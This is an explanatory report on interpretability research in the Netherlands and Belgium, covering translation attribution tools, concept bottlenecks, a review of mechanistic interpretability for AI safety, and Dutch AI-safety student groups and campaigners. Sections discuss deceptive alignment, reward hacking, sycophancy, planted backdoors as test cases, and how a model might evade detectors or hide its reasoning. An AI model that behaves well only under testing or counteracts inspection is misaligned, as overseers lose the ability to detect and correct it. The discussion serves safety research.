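In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. An insight is actionable if someone uses it to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as repairing a model or rejecting its advice. The standard has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. "This could inform safety research" is weak on both because it is vague and untested. The gender-bias study did much better because it identified the heads, specified what to do with them and measured the result, though only in a small model.

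Orgad and colleagues blame the field's weak practical record partly on its incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Using the tools also requires knowledge that most outsiders lack. For steering a language model, simpler approaches such as rewording the instructions often work better. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

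Ivan Titov addressed the same theme in a talk before Gabriele Sarti's defence. Its title included "From Frustration to Actionability", but it isn't clear from the title whose frustration he meant or what remedy he proposed. Sarti's thesis, *From Insights to Impact* (2025), is a worked example. In it, he set out to make translation systems more transparent, controllable and useful to professional translators. In a March 2026 talk, Sarti said his main aim had been to bring existing advances to the users of translation systems so that they could make better-informed choices, rather than to gain new theoretical understanding.

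One of the thesis's tools, PECoRe, traces which earlier words a translation depends on. To translate "I moved the table. It was very heavy." into French, a translator has to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it", and needs the first sentence to know that "it" refers to the table, a feminine noun in French. PECoRe compares the model's probabilities for each translated word with and without that first sentence. Where they differ sharply, as they should at "elle", it calculates which earlier words shifted the model away from the choice it would have made without context. In tests on popular translation models, Sarti and his co-authors found gender errors that arose because the model had linked a pronoun to the wrong noun.

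A model can also translate correctly for a bad reason. Sarti's example is "After she finished working, the pretty manager went home because she was tired". A model may predict the second "she" because of the first one, or because it associates "pretty" with women. Input attribution gives a hint about the cause and suggests which experiments to run, but Sarti cautions that it doesn't prove the cause.

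The thesis also tested whether any of this helped translators, as Sarti and Bisazza had promised at the start in *InDeep × NMT* (2022). In the first study, 18 professionals corrected machine translations into six languages. The time this saved depended heavily on the language, with the largest gains between closely related ones. Standard automatic quality scores predicted these gains poorly, so a developer relying on them could easily have misjudged what translators would find useful.

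In the second study, 42 professional translators received translations with possible errors highlighted. Some highlights came from a system trained to detect errors, some from the translation model's own uncertainty and some from human annotators. With each kind of highlight, the translators left 15% to 20% fewer critical errors than colleagues who worked without highlights, but they had to concentrate harder. The 2022 plan had been to look for gains in efficiency and enjoyment, so this wasn't quite the expected benefit.

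The source of the highlights made no meaningful difference on the broad measures. This result favors the uncertainty method, which did about as well as human annotators without needing human labels. Part of the benefit may also have come from drawing translators' attention to particular words, regardless of why those words were chosen. In that case, the study is better evidence of the value of highlights than of the value of looking inside the model.

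### Concept bottlenecks as a tool for oversight

Angela van Sprang builds readable steps into a model instead of searching for them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can check, then bases its answer on them. A bird classifier might first predict whether the bird has a striped chest. A user who notices a mistake in that prediction can correct it and get a new answer.

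Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, adapted the idea to a model that forecasts quantities such as electricity use. They divided one of its layers into three parts. They trained the first to resemble a simple formula that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, and the second to track the hour of the day. The third was free to learn anything else. Training minimised

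loss = (1 − α) × forecasting error + α × (1 − average similarity)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the first two parts with their intended concepts. The researchers set α to 0.3. They also removed a connection that would have let information bypass the layer.

In the more successful of two versions, the first part reached a similarity of 0.61 on electricity data and the second reached 0.77. The model's error on those data was 0.207 with the bottleneck and 0.280 without it, but the bottleneck made forecasts slightly worse on most of the other five datasets.

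The researchers then shifted the clock in the electricity data by up to 23 hours. When they replaced only the activations that represented the hour with those for the correct time, the forecasts became almost as good as before, with no retraining. The same repair made the other version's forecasts worse when the clock was only slightly wrong. In both versions, someone has to know how far off the clock is.

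The paper justifies the method by the need to understand forecasts in areas such as finance and energy. Van Sprang linked the method to AI oversight in her October 2025 talk, but the experiment only partly supports that link. The simple formula on its own had the lowest error on four of the six datasets, so an overseer could have used it instead of the opaque model. The free part is a more serious difficulty, because an overseer who feared hidden reasoning would want to look there first. The researchers could inspect it, and it seemed to handle rapid fluctuations, but nothing in the training ties it to a concept that people understand.

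Readable concepts improve oversight only if people use them well. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Trento with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The system's advice was right 80% of the time. People who saw only its answer were right on 81% of the emails and 79% of the birds. Those who could also see and change its concepts were right 83% of the time on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant.

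For oversight, the cases the system got wrong matter most. On the emails it got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues found no significant advantage of this kind with the birds. About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Those who did got 86% of the birds right, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

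### Will this work outlast today's models?

Critics can object that research on present users prepares only for present models. GPT-2 small was already four years old when Chintam and colleagues studied it. In the 2024 interview, the example of ChatGPT's weak logic was its claim that if five T-shirts take five hours to dry, thirty take 30 hours. Models now solve far harder problems, probably without much help from interpretability. Yonatan Belinkov, Hanna's co-author on the comparison of formal and functional tasks, concedes in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that interpretability hasn't been able to fix such silly mistakes. Sarti's highlights also depend on a translator reading every sentence, which no one does when an AI agent works unattended for hours.

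Some present problems persist or even get worse as models grow, and Orgad and colleagues count bias and invented facts among them. They see a role for interpretability here because ordinary tests show that a model fails but not why. A method that explains a bias in today's models may therefore still be needed for later ones, although someone would have to show that it works on them. In 2024, Choenni didn't know whether the problem of stereotypes would resolve itself if models were trained on enough languages.

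Researchers who work on current models can also worry about future ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned to tasks that it can test on today's models. The team chooses tasks as stand-ins for critical safety problems, whereas Sarti chose problems that translators already had, but in both cases the results can prove the researchers wrong.

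Methods developed for one purpose can also serve the other. Sarti, whose thesis won a prize from the European Association for Machine Translation (EAMT), now works at Northeastern University in the United States on tools for studying the most advanced language models. He has also begun to study whether AI agents pursue goals, so far in a toy setting. At his March talk, someone asked about using PECoRe to bring out knowledge that a model suppresses. Sarti hadn't tried it but thought it promising. He gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model produce a certain word. He said attribution would find the trigger, which a check that only compares the model's answer with its sources would miss.

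The objection still has some force for deception. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly rule out deceptive capabilities without understanding how a model makes its decisions. Translators can point out a wrong pronoun, but users whom a model has deceived don't know they have anything to report. Researchers who take their problems only from users are therefore likely to start studying deception late.

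## Interpretability as protection against catastrophe and the student groups that promote it

Looking inside a model can reveal deception that its users have missed. The most detailed case for doing so from the Netherlands is probably *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska, then a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, and his supervisor Efstratios Gavves. They call understanding AI systems "a societal imperative" and write that mechanistic interpretability could help prevent catastrophes as those systems become more powerful. Bereska also co-founded a group in Amsterdam that promotes AI safety research, and students at several other Dutch universities have set up similar groups.

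### Why good behaviour may not be enough

Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, but models with different aims can behave the same way. In spring 2023, Jan Wehner, then a master's student in Delft, gave an example in *Humans of TU Delft*, an interview with the university's paper, Delta. A developer rewards an AI for its score in a video game, hoping it will learn to play well. If the AI finds a bug that raises the score, it may exploit the bug and never learn to play.

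Anyone who watches that game can see the problem, but a more capable model could hide it. If a model has an aim its developers would reject and can tell when they are testing it, it has a reason to behave well during the test, because the developers will release only a model that passes. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves called this deceptive alignment and described it as hypothetical.

If such models exist, passing a test is weak evidence of good aims. The rule for updating probabilities shows how weak:

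odds of deception after a pass = odds before × (chance that a deceptive model passes / chance that an honest model passes)

If both kinds of model always pass, the fraction is 1 and the developers learn nothing from the test, however many times they run it.

The last claim is that the two models might still differ inside. A deceptive model presumably has to represent both what its testers want to see and what it would otherwise do, and researchers might find traces of this in its activations. If one model in 100 is deceptive, and a detector flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, a flagged model has about a 14% chance of being deceptive. Most alarms would be false, but the developers would know which models to examine more closely.

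A figure like 80% would be hard to establish, because measuring it requires models known to be deceptive. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves saw little evidence that deception had emerged in the models of the time, apart from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They suggested practising on trojans, another name for the backdoors that Sarti mentioned in his talk. Researchers plant these hidden triggers through the training data, so they know what a detector should find. Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that trojans are an imperfect substitute, because a trojan usually changes a model's behaviour at once, whereas deception can be gradual and, at first, entirely internal. A detector that finds most trojans could therefore miss most deceptive models.

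They also write that deception is "by definition" not apparent from behaviour alone, which is true only of deception that succeeds. A model that lies badly will contradict itself, or misbehave in a test it mistakes for real use. The case for examining models' internals therefore grows stronger as models become more capable, and is stronger now than when the review appeared. Some of Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models already hide their reasoning.

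Alexander Müller, who directs Safe AI Netherlands, an organisation with chapters in three university cities, goes further. He thinks people can't trust these systems at all unless they can look inside and understand them. The argument supports only a narrower claim, about systems that might behave differently when they are being tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and trials were enough to show that it did because a drug doesn't change its behaviour in a trial.

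### The review's map of the field

Bereska and Gavves compare the change in their field to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. They distinguish four approaches to studying a network. For example, an investigator who suspects that a coding assistant lied about editing a file could take a behavioural approach, asking the same question in many ways and comparing the answers. With an attributional approach, the investigator would calculate which words in the question most influenced the answer. With a concept-based approach, they would train a probe to detect whether the assistant represents its own statement as true. With a mechanistic approach, they would trace, component by component, the computation that produced the statement.

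The safety researchers in Amsterdam characterise mechanistic interpretability partly by its aim of specifying a network's computation completely, if possible as explicitly as a computer program, and partly by its "strong motivation towards AI safety". Defining a field by its motive is awkward, because people can share a method without sharing the motive. One of the circuit studies they cite, on how GPT-2 compares numbers, is by Hanna, whose own field of interest is linguistics. They also cite Jumelet, so they knew at least some of the ILLC's work. They concede that no clear line separates their kind of probing from the kind that looks for linguistic information.

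The review sorts methods by four properties. A method can rely on observation or intervention, and researchers can apply it during or after training. It can be local, covering particular components, or global, covering the whole model. It can also give a partial or a comprehensive account. The table shows how Bereska and Gavves classify six methods used after training.

| Method | What researchers do | Type | Scope | Account |
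|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier on the activations | Observation | Either | Either |
| Logit lens | Convert a middle layer's activations into the word the model would predict if it stopped there | Observation | Global | Partial |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split the activations into many features | Observation | Either | Comprehensive |
| Activation patching | Swap activations between two runs | Intervention | Local | Partial |
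| Path patching | Swap only what one component passes to another | Intervention | Either | Either |
| Causal abstraction | Check whether a simple causal model predicts the effect of such swaps | Intervention | Global | Comprehensive |

Sparse autoencoders have so far been less comprehensive than researchers hope, as Hanna and Mueller's incomplete set of 65 features showed. Other researchers design networks to be easier to interpret from the start. Bereska and Gavves mention Lee Sharkey's proposal to use bilinear layers for this purpose, which Sharkey then pursued with Dooms and Oramas of Antwerp.

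Chintam and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run of a model into another, to find gender bias. The direction of copying matters, especially in a search for deception. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model lie. Copying one component's activations from a run in which the model lies into an honest run produces the lie. Copying one component's activations from the honest run into the lying run doesn't stop the lie, because the other component still produces it, so neither appears to matter. If the lie needs both components, the results are reversed. Copying one component's activations from the honest run stops the lie, while copying one component's activations from the lying run has no effect. Researchers therefore have to try both directions.

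Some safety researchers hope for "enumerative safety", which would mean listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. A toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe helps to explain why the list could be very long. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the errors, weighted by how important each feature is:

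loss = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the review's illustration, a network has to fit five features into two numbers. It can store more features when each is active less often, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. A feature for deceiving overseers would presumably be active only rarely, so it would be a good candidate for sharing space with other features. The number of nearly separate directions available for features also grows exponentially with the size of the layer, so nobody can tell in advance how long a complete list of features would be.

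### Claimed benefits and acknowledged dangers

Bereska and Gavves see uses for interpretability before, during and after training. Before training, developers could choose a design that is easier to inspect. During training, they could spot early signs of misalignment and correct it. Afterwards, they could check whether the model is honest or deceptive. Researchers could also find and erase dangerous information in a model, or find concrete evidence of theoretical risks that could persuade competing companies to be more careful.

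The review also includes bolder proposals. If researchers could locate the part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, and the model's representation of human values, they might be able to make the search pursue those values. Another idea, microscope AI, is to extract what a model has learned about the world without ever letting it act. These ideas were speculative in 2024, and they require understanding a model far more completely than anyone then understood even a small language model.

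Correcting a model during training could backfire. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, they may get a model that doesn't deceive or one that the detector can't read. Later in the review, Bereska and Gavves warn that training could make a model's internals harder to interpret, and that a capable model might develop components that predict and counteract the methods used on it. Developers could use the detector only for a final check, but then they would lose the chance to correct the model early.

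Tests of honesty have a different weakness. One method that Bereska and Gavves discuss looks for a direction in the activations that treats a statement and its negation consistently:

p(statement is true) + p(negation is true) = 1

Researchers hope this direction tracks whether the model represents a statement as true. But critics showed that arbitrary properties can satisfy the condition just as well. For example, the direction might track whether a character the model is imitating would agree with the statement.

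Bereska and Gavves first discuss the danger that interpretability could speed up the development of more powerful AI. They write that it had historically had little such effect, but list recent exceptions. Studies of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model pick up patterns from its input, had inspired improvements to network designs, and the logit lens had led to efficiency gains. They add that automated interpretability might one day help AI systems improve themselves. Some researchers they cite recommend being selective about what to publish. Bereska and Gavves want the field to keep to a norm of not advancing capabilities, which is hard to follow because an explanation of how a model does something well often suggests how to make it do that better.

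A government could also use a technique for erasing dangerous knowledge from models to erase facts it dislikes, and an attacker could use knowledge of a model's internals to break its safeguards. Bereska and Gavves also worry about overconfidence, and criticise the habit of presenting a few convincing examples, often from toy models. A company that releases a model because a detector flagged nothing may be worse off than one that knows it has no detector.

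Bereska and Gavves also argue that mechanistic interpretability can address only some kinds of risk. Looking inside a model may reveal that it is deceptive or about to gain a new ability. It is less likely to help when harm builds up gradually through the economy, or through many AI systems interacting, even if each system does what its users want. They conclude that how useful people find mechanistic interpretability depends largely on which of these risks they expect. People who agree about what it can do may therefore disagree about whether to fund it.

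Parts of the review are now out of date. Bereska and Gavves describe the leading models of 2024, which learned mainly by predicting text, as relatively safe, and treat reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as important for the next generation. The models in Mills's report, which learn from rewards for passing tests, belong to that next generation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. None of its 27 authors gives a Dutch or Belgian affiliation.

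### The AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam

On his website, Bereska says he is dedicated to making AI safer through mechanistic interpretability. He and several other doctoral students founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam in September 2023. According to Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, they had been alarmed by the rapid progress of models such as ChatGPT and by a letter about the risks to humanity signed by Elon Musk and researchers at the university. This was apparently the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bereska was already interested in the alignment problem that month, when he gave a talk on it at the university.

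One of the initiative's first events, in September 2023, was the Amsterdam part of an online talk by OpenAI researchers on AI and existential risk. More than 1,500 people attended the talk across four Dutch universities, according to HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*.

A panel discussion called "AI Risks: From Today to Doomsday" followed in October. The Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative hosted it, and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, sponsored it. Ajeya Cotra gave the keynote. Cotra led grants for technical research on catastrophic AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a US funder. The slides name four panellists:

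- Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, who had recently spoken in public about existential risk
- Eric Nalisnick, an assistant professor at the university's Informatics Institute, who worked on probabilistic models
- Iris Groen, also an assistant professor there, who studied human vision
- Jakub Tomczak of Eindhoven University of Technology, who worked on models that generate data

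Neither Cotra nor any of the panellists came from the ILLC, and the slides don't describe any of them as an interpretability researcher. Bakker came closest, and later prepared lecture material on developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. The ILLC's absence from a panel of four is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the organisers may have invited someone who couldn't come and no audience list is public. The programme also covered risks other than extinction. The panellists had to say which risk worried them most, and the suggestions included misuse, concentration of power and social bias as well as an AI takeover.

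Bereska told Stoop that open academic debate about such "science fiction-like" systems had been unheard of at the university a year earlier. He personally approached lecturers to get the subject into the curriculum and was pleasantly surprised by how open they were. The clearest documented result is a section on AI safety in a master's course on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. According to *academic*, a page on Bereska's website, Leon Lang prepared the material on training models from human feedback, Bakker prepared the material on developmental interpretability, and Bereska prepared the material on mechanistic interpretability.

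In November 2023, Bereska adapted his case to an audience of ELLIS researchers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, many of whom work on making AI more capable (Bereska, 2023). The first reason he gave them to care about alignment was that public fear of AI might threaten their jobs. The second was existential risk, and the third was that misalignment could at least delay the deployment of AI.

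By September 2024 the initiative had grown from a handful of researchers to about 60 students and doctoral students. Bereska had expected researchers to join and was surprised by how many students did. He said the biggest concerns came from students. He also saw an ethical difficulty in the research, because studying deception requires models that can deceive. He compared this to research in which virologists make viruses more dangerous.

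Of the 19 student projects that Bereska lists as supervisor, nine are medical, and most of those concern the pancreas. One of the others studies how language models represent truth, which bears directly on tests for honesty. Another uses "eliciting latent knowledge", a technique that the review lists among strategies for alignment, to look for the mechanisms of bias. A third examines whether AI discriminates in hiring. Although Bereska's own reason was the survival of humanity, he also helped students study present harms, in one case with a method from the safety literature.

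The group still exists, now as AI Safety Amsterdam, and describes its purpose as reducing the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. It runs courses on technical safety and on governance, using a curriculum from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety. It also has a small group of master's students who do mechanistic interpretability, supervised by Leon Eshuijs. He is the only supervisor on the website's *Research Hub* page, which doesn't give his university and lists the students' research as still in progress. The *About us* page gives the University of Amsterdam as an affiliation and still names Bereska as the supervisor, so that part of the website is probably out of date.

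### Bereska's forecast for 2027

In the 2024 interview, Bereska said it was "not unlikely" that AGI would arrive by 2027. Stoop describes AGI as autonomous systems that surpass human intelligence. Bereska gave the more concrete example of language models that could automate most of his own research activities.

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Also in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October. Because these agents fail at more than half of such tasks, they have not automated most of a doctoral student's work, but they are far closer to doing so than any system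 that existed in 2024. With 2027 still to come, the forecast looks reasonable.

In the same interview, Bereska separately claimed that such systems could do devastating and irreversible damage. If they arrived on schedule, the question of whether they could do such damage would be more urgent but still open.

### Groups at other Dutch universities

The best figures for the other groups date from November 2023, when HenningB and Herbert described the first meetings of a national forum. The forum's members were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and included the campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. The courses in the table introduced students to AI safety through weekly readings and discussions.

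| City | People who had completed a course | People who had attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

The groups found it easier to attract students than academics. HenningB and Herbert list a shortage of academics who would offer or support safety projects, and of senior mentors for people who had finished a course. They also considered catastrophic risk a taboo subject in the media. The forum planned a strategy for approaching established academics, but its members soon found they had no time for working groups. HenningB and Herbert expected them to settle for sharing information.

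Of the student groups, the AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) has the best-documented activities. It set out to raise awareness of the full range of existing and potential harms from AI. It describes power-seeking AI as a more speculative risk than misuse or inequality, but one with profound consequences. According to AISIG's *Practicing Public Outreach*, its public writing covers subjects "ranging from bias to extinction risks". This breadth makes the group hard to place in a single framing.

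In the 2024–25 academic year, AISIG set up discussion groups on three subjects, including interpretability. AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* describes the aim as finding the circuits and algorithms that networks use, and AISIG promises each group at least one expert or experienced student. According to AISIG's *Courses*, the technical version of that year's course also had extra sessions on mechanistic interpretability. Both activities were independent of the University of Groningen. AISIG also matches students with supervisors and offers money for computing, but doesn't say where the money comes from.

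Steve Abreu, a doctoral student in brain-inspired computing, is the clearest link to research staff in Groningen. Abreu says in *Steve Abreu @ AISIG* that he left for a start-up in San Francisco in September 2025. That year he and Müller co-wrote a paper on steering language models by changing their activations. The work is close to interpretability, but Abreu was in a different research group from Arianna Bisazza, InDeep's principal investigator in Groningen.

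The Groningen group has since become the founding chapter of Safe AI Netherlands, which also has chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Müller, a master's student in Groningen, reports more than nine rounds of its course, over 100 participants and four research supervisors, some of them assistant professors. The organisation has also worked on a framework for governing AI with Westerkwartier, a municipality near Groningen. A separate Dutch Network for AI Safety launched at an event for which 37 people had signed up, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*.

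In Utrecht, a talk by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a research fellow at Anthropic, drew 62 people, according to AI Safety Utrecht's *AISU Safety Research Talk*. The talk opened a course on the fundamentals of AI safety, so some students in Utrecht were introduced to the subject by a researcher from an industry lab. The chapter's technical course covered interpretability, according to SAIN Utrecht's *Closing Dinner*. The chapter was still active in September 2026, when SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Workshop* invited people with no technical background to try to break a chatbot's safety rules. The event's listing showed three attendees.

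Delft had the most active group in 2023. Wehner ran it with four other students, and 20 to 30 people took part regularly when it was about four months old. The current sizes of the Delft group and the Eindhoven AI Safety Team are unclear. The Eindhoven team aims to give people a place to learn about and discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative has almost the same aim but works mainly on governance. Alishahi and Chrupała do their interpretability research in Tilburg too, but a student group that concentrates on governance has less reason to seek them out.

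### Belgium

Belgium has fewer documented student groups than the Netherlands, and none has a known link to interpretability researchers. The Leuven AI Forum brings together students, academics, companies and policymakers, but its subjects are AI policy and ethics, and it may no longer be active. It is unclear whether Ghent has an AI safety student group.

Brussels has attracted organisers because the European Union makes its AI policy there. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) noted in an undated appeal, *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, that the city had several think tanks working on AI safety but no established group with paid staff to reach students and professionals. BlueDot Impact has since supported events in the city. One, its *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, drew 62 people to discuss whether the EU can shape AI safety worldwide. Another, Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing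 Europe*, was about how well Europe is preparing for advanced AI. Both were aimed more at policy professionals than at students who might go into interpretability research.

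## Whether warnings of extinction distract from other harms

The student groups mostly reach people already curious about AI safety, while two Dutch campaign groups try to convince everyone else that AI could end humanity. Critics object that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does. If they are right, the catastrophic-risk framing of interpretability may gain support at the expense of the present-harms framing. The objection can be about public concern, regulation or funding, and evidence on one doesn't settle the others.

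### The campaigners

Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its first target was at least 25% more articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by the end of March 2022. Its founders had already listed "crowding out other important topics" among the possible side effects of such publicity, but they set the worry aside after reading social media responses to earlier articles about existential risk. Those responses were weak evidence, because readers' comments don't show which subjects an editor dropped to make room.

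The founders paid for the Observatory themselves at first. In a later appeal for donations, Barten listed grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations. He described the grants as modest and said the organisation had enough money for about five months. By then, it had placed four articles in *TIME* and around 20 other items in the media over two years. Van Heezik (2023) wrote in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who owns part of Anthropic, also supported the Observatory.

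The Existential Risk Observatory now campaigns for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten proposed in TIME in 2024 and developed with two co-authors (Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*). According to the Observatory's summary, countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes determined that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on how well those institutes can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and interpretability might help them do so.

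PauseAI wants a pause without waiting for such a finding. Joep Meindertsma, one of its founders, ran a Dutch IT company before becoming a full-time activist. In May 2023 the group's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco and at Google DeepMind in London. Later that year Meindertsma told van Heezik that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year, but none appeared in that time. He worried most about a catastrophe short of extinction, in which people use AI to hack the computer systems that supply chains depend on. Such an attack would require only an AI that finds security flaws better than a good hacker does.

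The Observatory held its first public debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, gave the main talk by video link. Two members of parliament then joined a panel with a civil servant from the interior ministry, Tim Bakker, and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Bakker later spoke at the Amsterdam student group's panel. All 320 free tickets were taken. The evening cost less than 2,000 euros and required about four weeks' work by two staff members.

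The Existential Risk Observatory said openly that it wanted the experts to influence the politicians, and that it chose not to invite a sceptic because that might have made the evening less effective. Several people in the audience said they would have preferred more of a debate. Both politicians asked for a follow-up meeting, so the event gained the campaigners access, but it is poor evidence that their case would withstand criticism from an informed opponent.

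Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam suggested that the Observatory publish an account of the evening, and reviewed the draft. Bakker's later course material on developmental interpretability makes him the closest known link between the Observatory and interpretability research. Neither he nor Lang is one of the ILLC's linguistically minded researchers.

Pakhuis de Zwijger lists four speakers for the second debate: Meindertsma, Brakel, Connor Leahy of the London AI safety company Conjecture, and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66. None of them worked at a university. Dekker-Abdulaziz had recently proposed a motion asking for more scientific research on AI safety, which parliament passed unanimously.

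### The petition of 2023

In June 2023 Meindertsma helped launch a petition called "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). According to Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, its initiators were Kees Verhoeven, a former D66 member of parliament, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the governing party VVD. They argued that politicians had been too passive about social media and should not repeat the mistake. They wanted European rules on AI before the end of the year, a survey by every ministry of the areas AI would fundamentally change, and more scientific knowledge of the subject.

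Meindertsma told van Heezik that he had written an earlier version that gave more space to existential risk. The organisers expected that version to attract fewer signatories, so they shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Meindertsma saw no conflict between the two concerns and said that people who worry about extinction also pay close attention to other dangers.

Waag, one of InDeep's partners, and the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom still refused to sign. Van Heezik attributes this to such organisations' strong aversion to talk of existential risk, but he quotes neither organisation on its reasons, and they may have had others. Nothing connects Waag's refusal to InDeep's research.

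In this case, present harms displaced extinction from most of the text. The mention that remained may still have lost the petition two natural allies, which is a different problem from distraction. The organisers probably judged their public correctly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages centred on existential risk have not led to sustained mobilisation. Their message tests suggest that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

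A more recent campaign raises both concerns together. WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026) ("AI for people, not for tech billionaires!") is a petition to the European Union that began in August 2026, after a Meta AI system reportedly hacked a company. The petitioners want a pause on dangerous AI systems until developers can prove to independent inspectors that the systems are safe. They also ask for better data protection and for companies to be legally liable for the harm they cause. They thus use the fear of losing control to argue for regulating present harms as well.

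### Dobbe's objection

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, disagrees with Meindertsma. He told van Heezik that the story about existential risk diverts attention from existing risks, and that technology companies find it a convenient way to avoid regulation. A company that talks about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet can say less about the product it sells. Dobbe also blames opportunism, saying that donors have put millions into think tanks on the subject and that prizes and scholarships tempt students at leading universities to work on it.

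Britain in late 2023 is the best example for his side. That October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted a statement on the risk of extinction that many technology executives had signed. He promised an institute to study AI safety and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Trade unions and human rights organisations complained that the government hadn't invited the communities and workers most affected by AI to its safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak did mention disinformation, bias and cyberattacks in the same speech, but he offered research on them instead of rules.

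The argument from corporate interest is weaker against the Dutch campaigners. Van Heezik points out that Tallinn could profit from public concern about safety if that concern drives customers to Anthropic. But the Observatory wants a treaty that could stop Anthropic from developing its next model, and PauseAI wants development to stop now. A company might welcome vague talk about distant dangers, but it has little reason to welcome either of these demands. A warning can also be true even if the person who funds it stands to gain.

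Dobbe also doubts that anyone can build safety into an AI system through alignment, because safety depends on how and where people use the system. He says there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer. On this view, a benefits office could fully understand a model's internal workings and still not know whether it should use the model to look for fraud. This is a good point about tools, but it fits AI agents less well. Unlike hammers, agents have behaviour of their own, so their internals may be worth inspecting for signs of deception.

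Dobbe wants independent teams from many disciplines to study every kind of risk, including long-term ones. He fears that without such teams governments will engage in "safety washing", a show of concern that leaves companies free to do as they like. He and other critics say there is no scientific evidence that AI will cause extinction. Meindertsma replies that proof matters less when the possible harm is so great, and that a scenario people can imagine is reason enough for research and precaution. Zuidema's remark on Bluesky may reflect some sympathy with Dobbe's view.

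### Academics who warned of catastrophe

Some Dutch academics signed the pause letter of March 2023. filmstudies.nl's *UvA scholars sign open letter* reports that scholars at the University of Amsterdam were among them but names only Amir Vudka, who teaches film. Two signatories in Eindhoven explained why they signed to Cursor, the university's magazine, in *AI has the potential to save humanity*. Neither was an interpretability researcher, though both objected that nobody knew why GPT-4 gave the answers it did.

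Wim Nuijten, the scientific director of Eindhoven's AI institute, feared that a system with general intelligence might pursue its own plans and find people in the way. He thought such a system might well be less than twenty years away, and that alignment research was making too little progress. His fear of extinction clearly hadn't stopped him from taking an interest in rules for existing systems. At the same time, he was following the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, to which his university had proposed amendments meant to keep the protection of individuals while sparing university research some of the paperwork.

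Daniel Kapitan, a fellow of the same institute, signed for other reasons. He worried about disinformation and the power of large technology companies, which he wanted governments to break up. He thought the climate crisis was a bigger problem than AI, because people can always switch off a computer.

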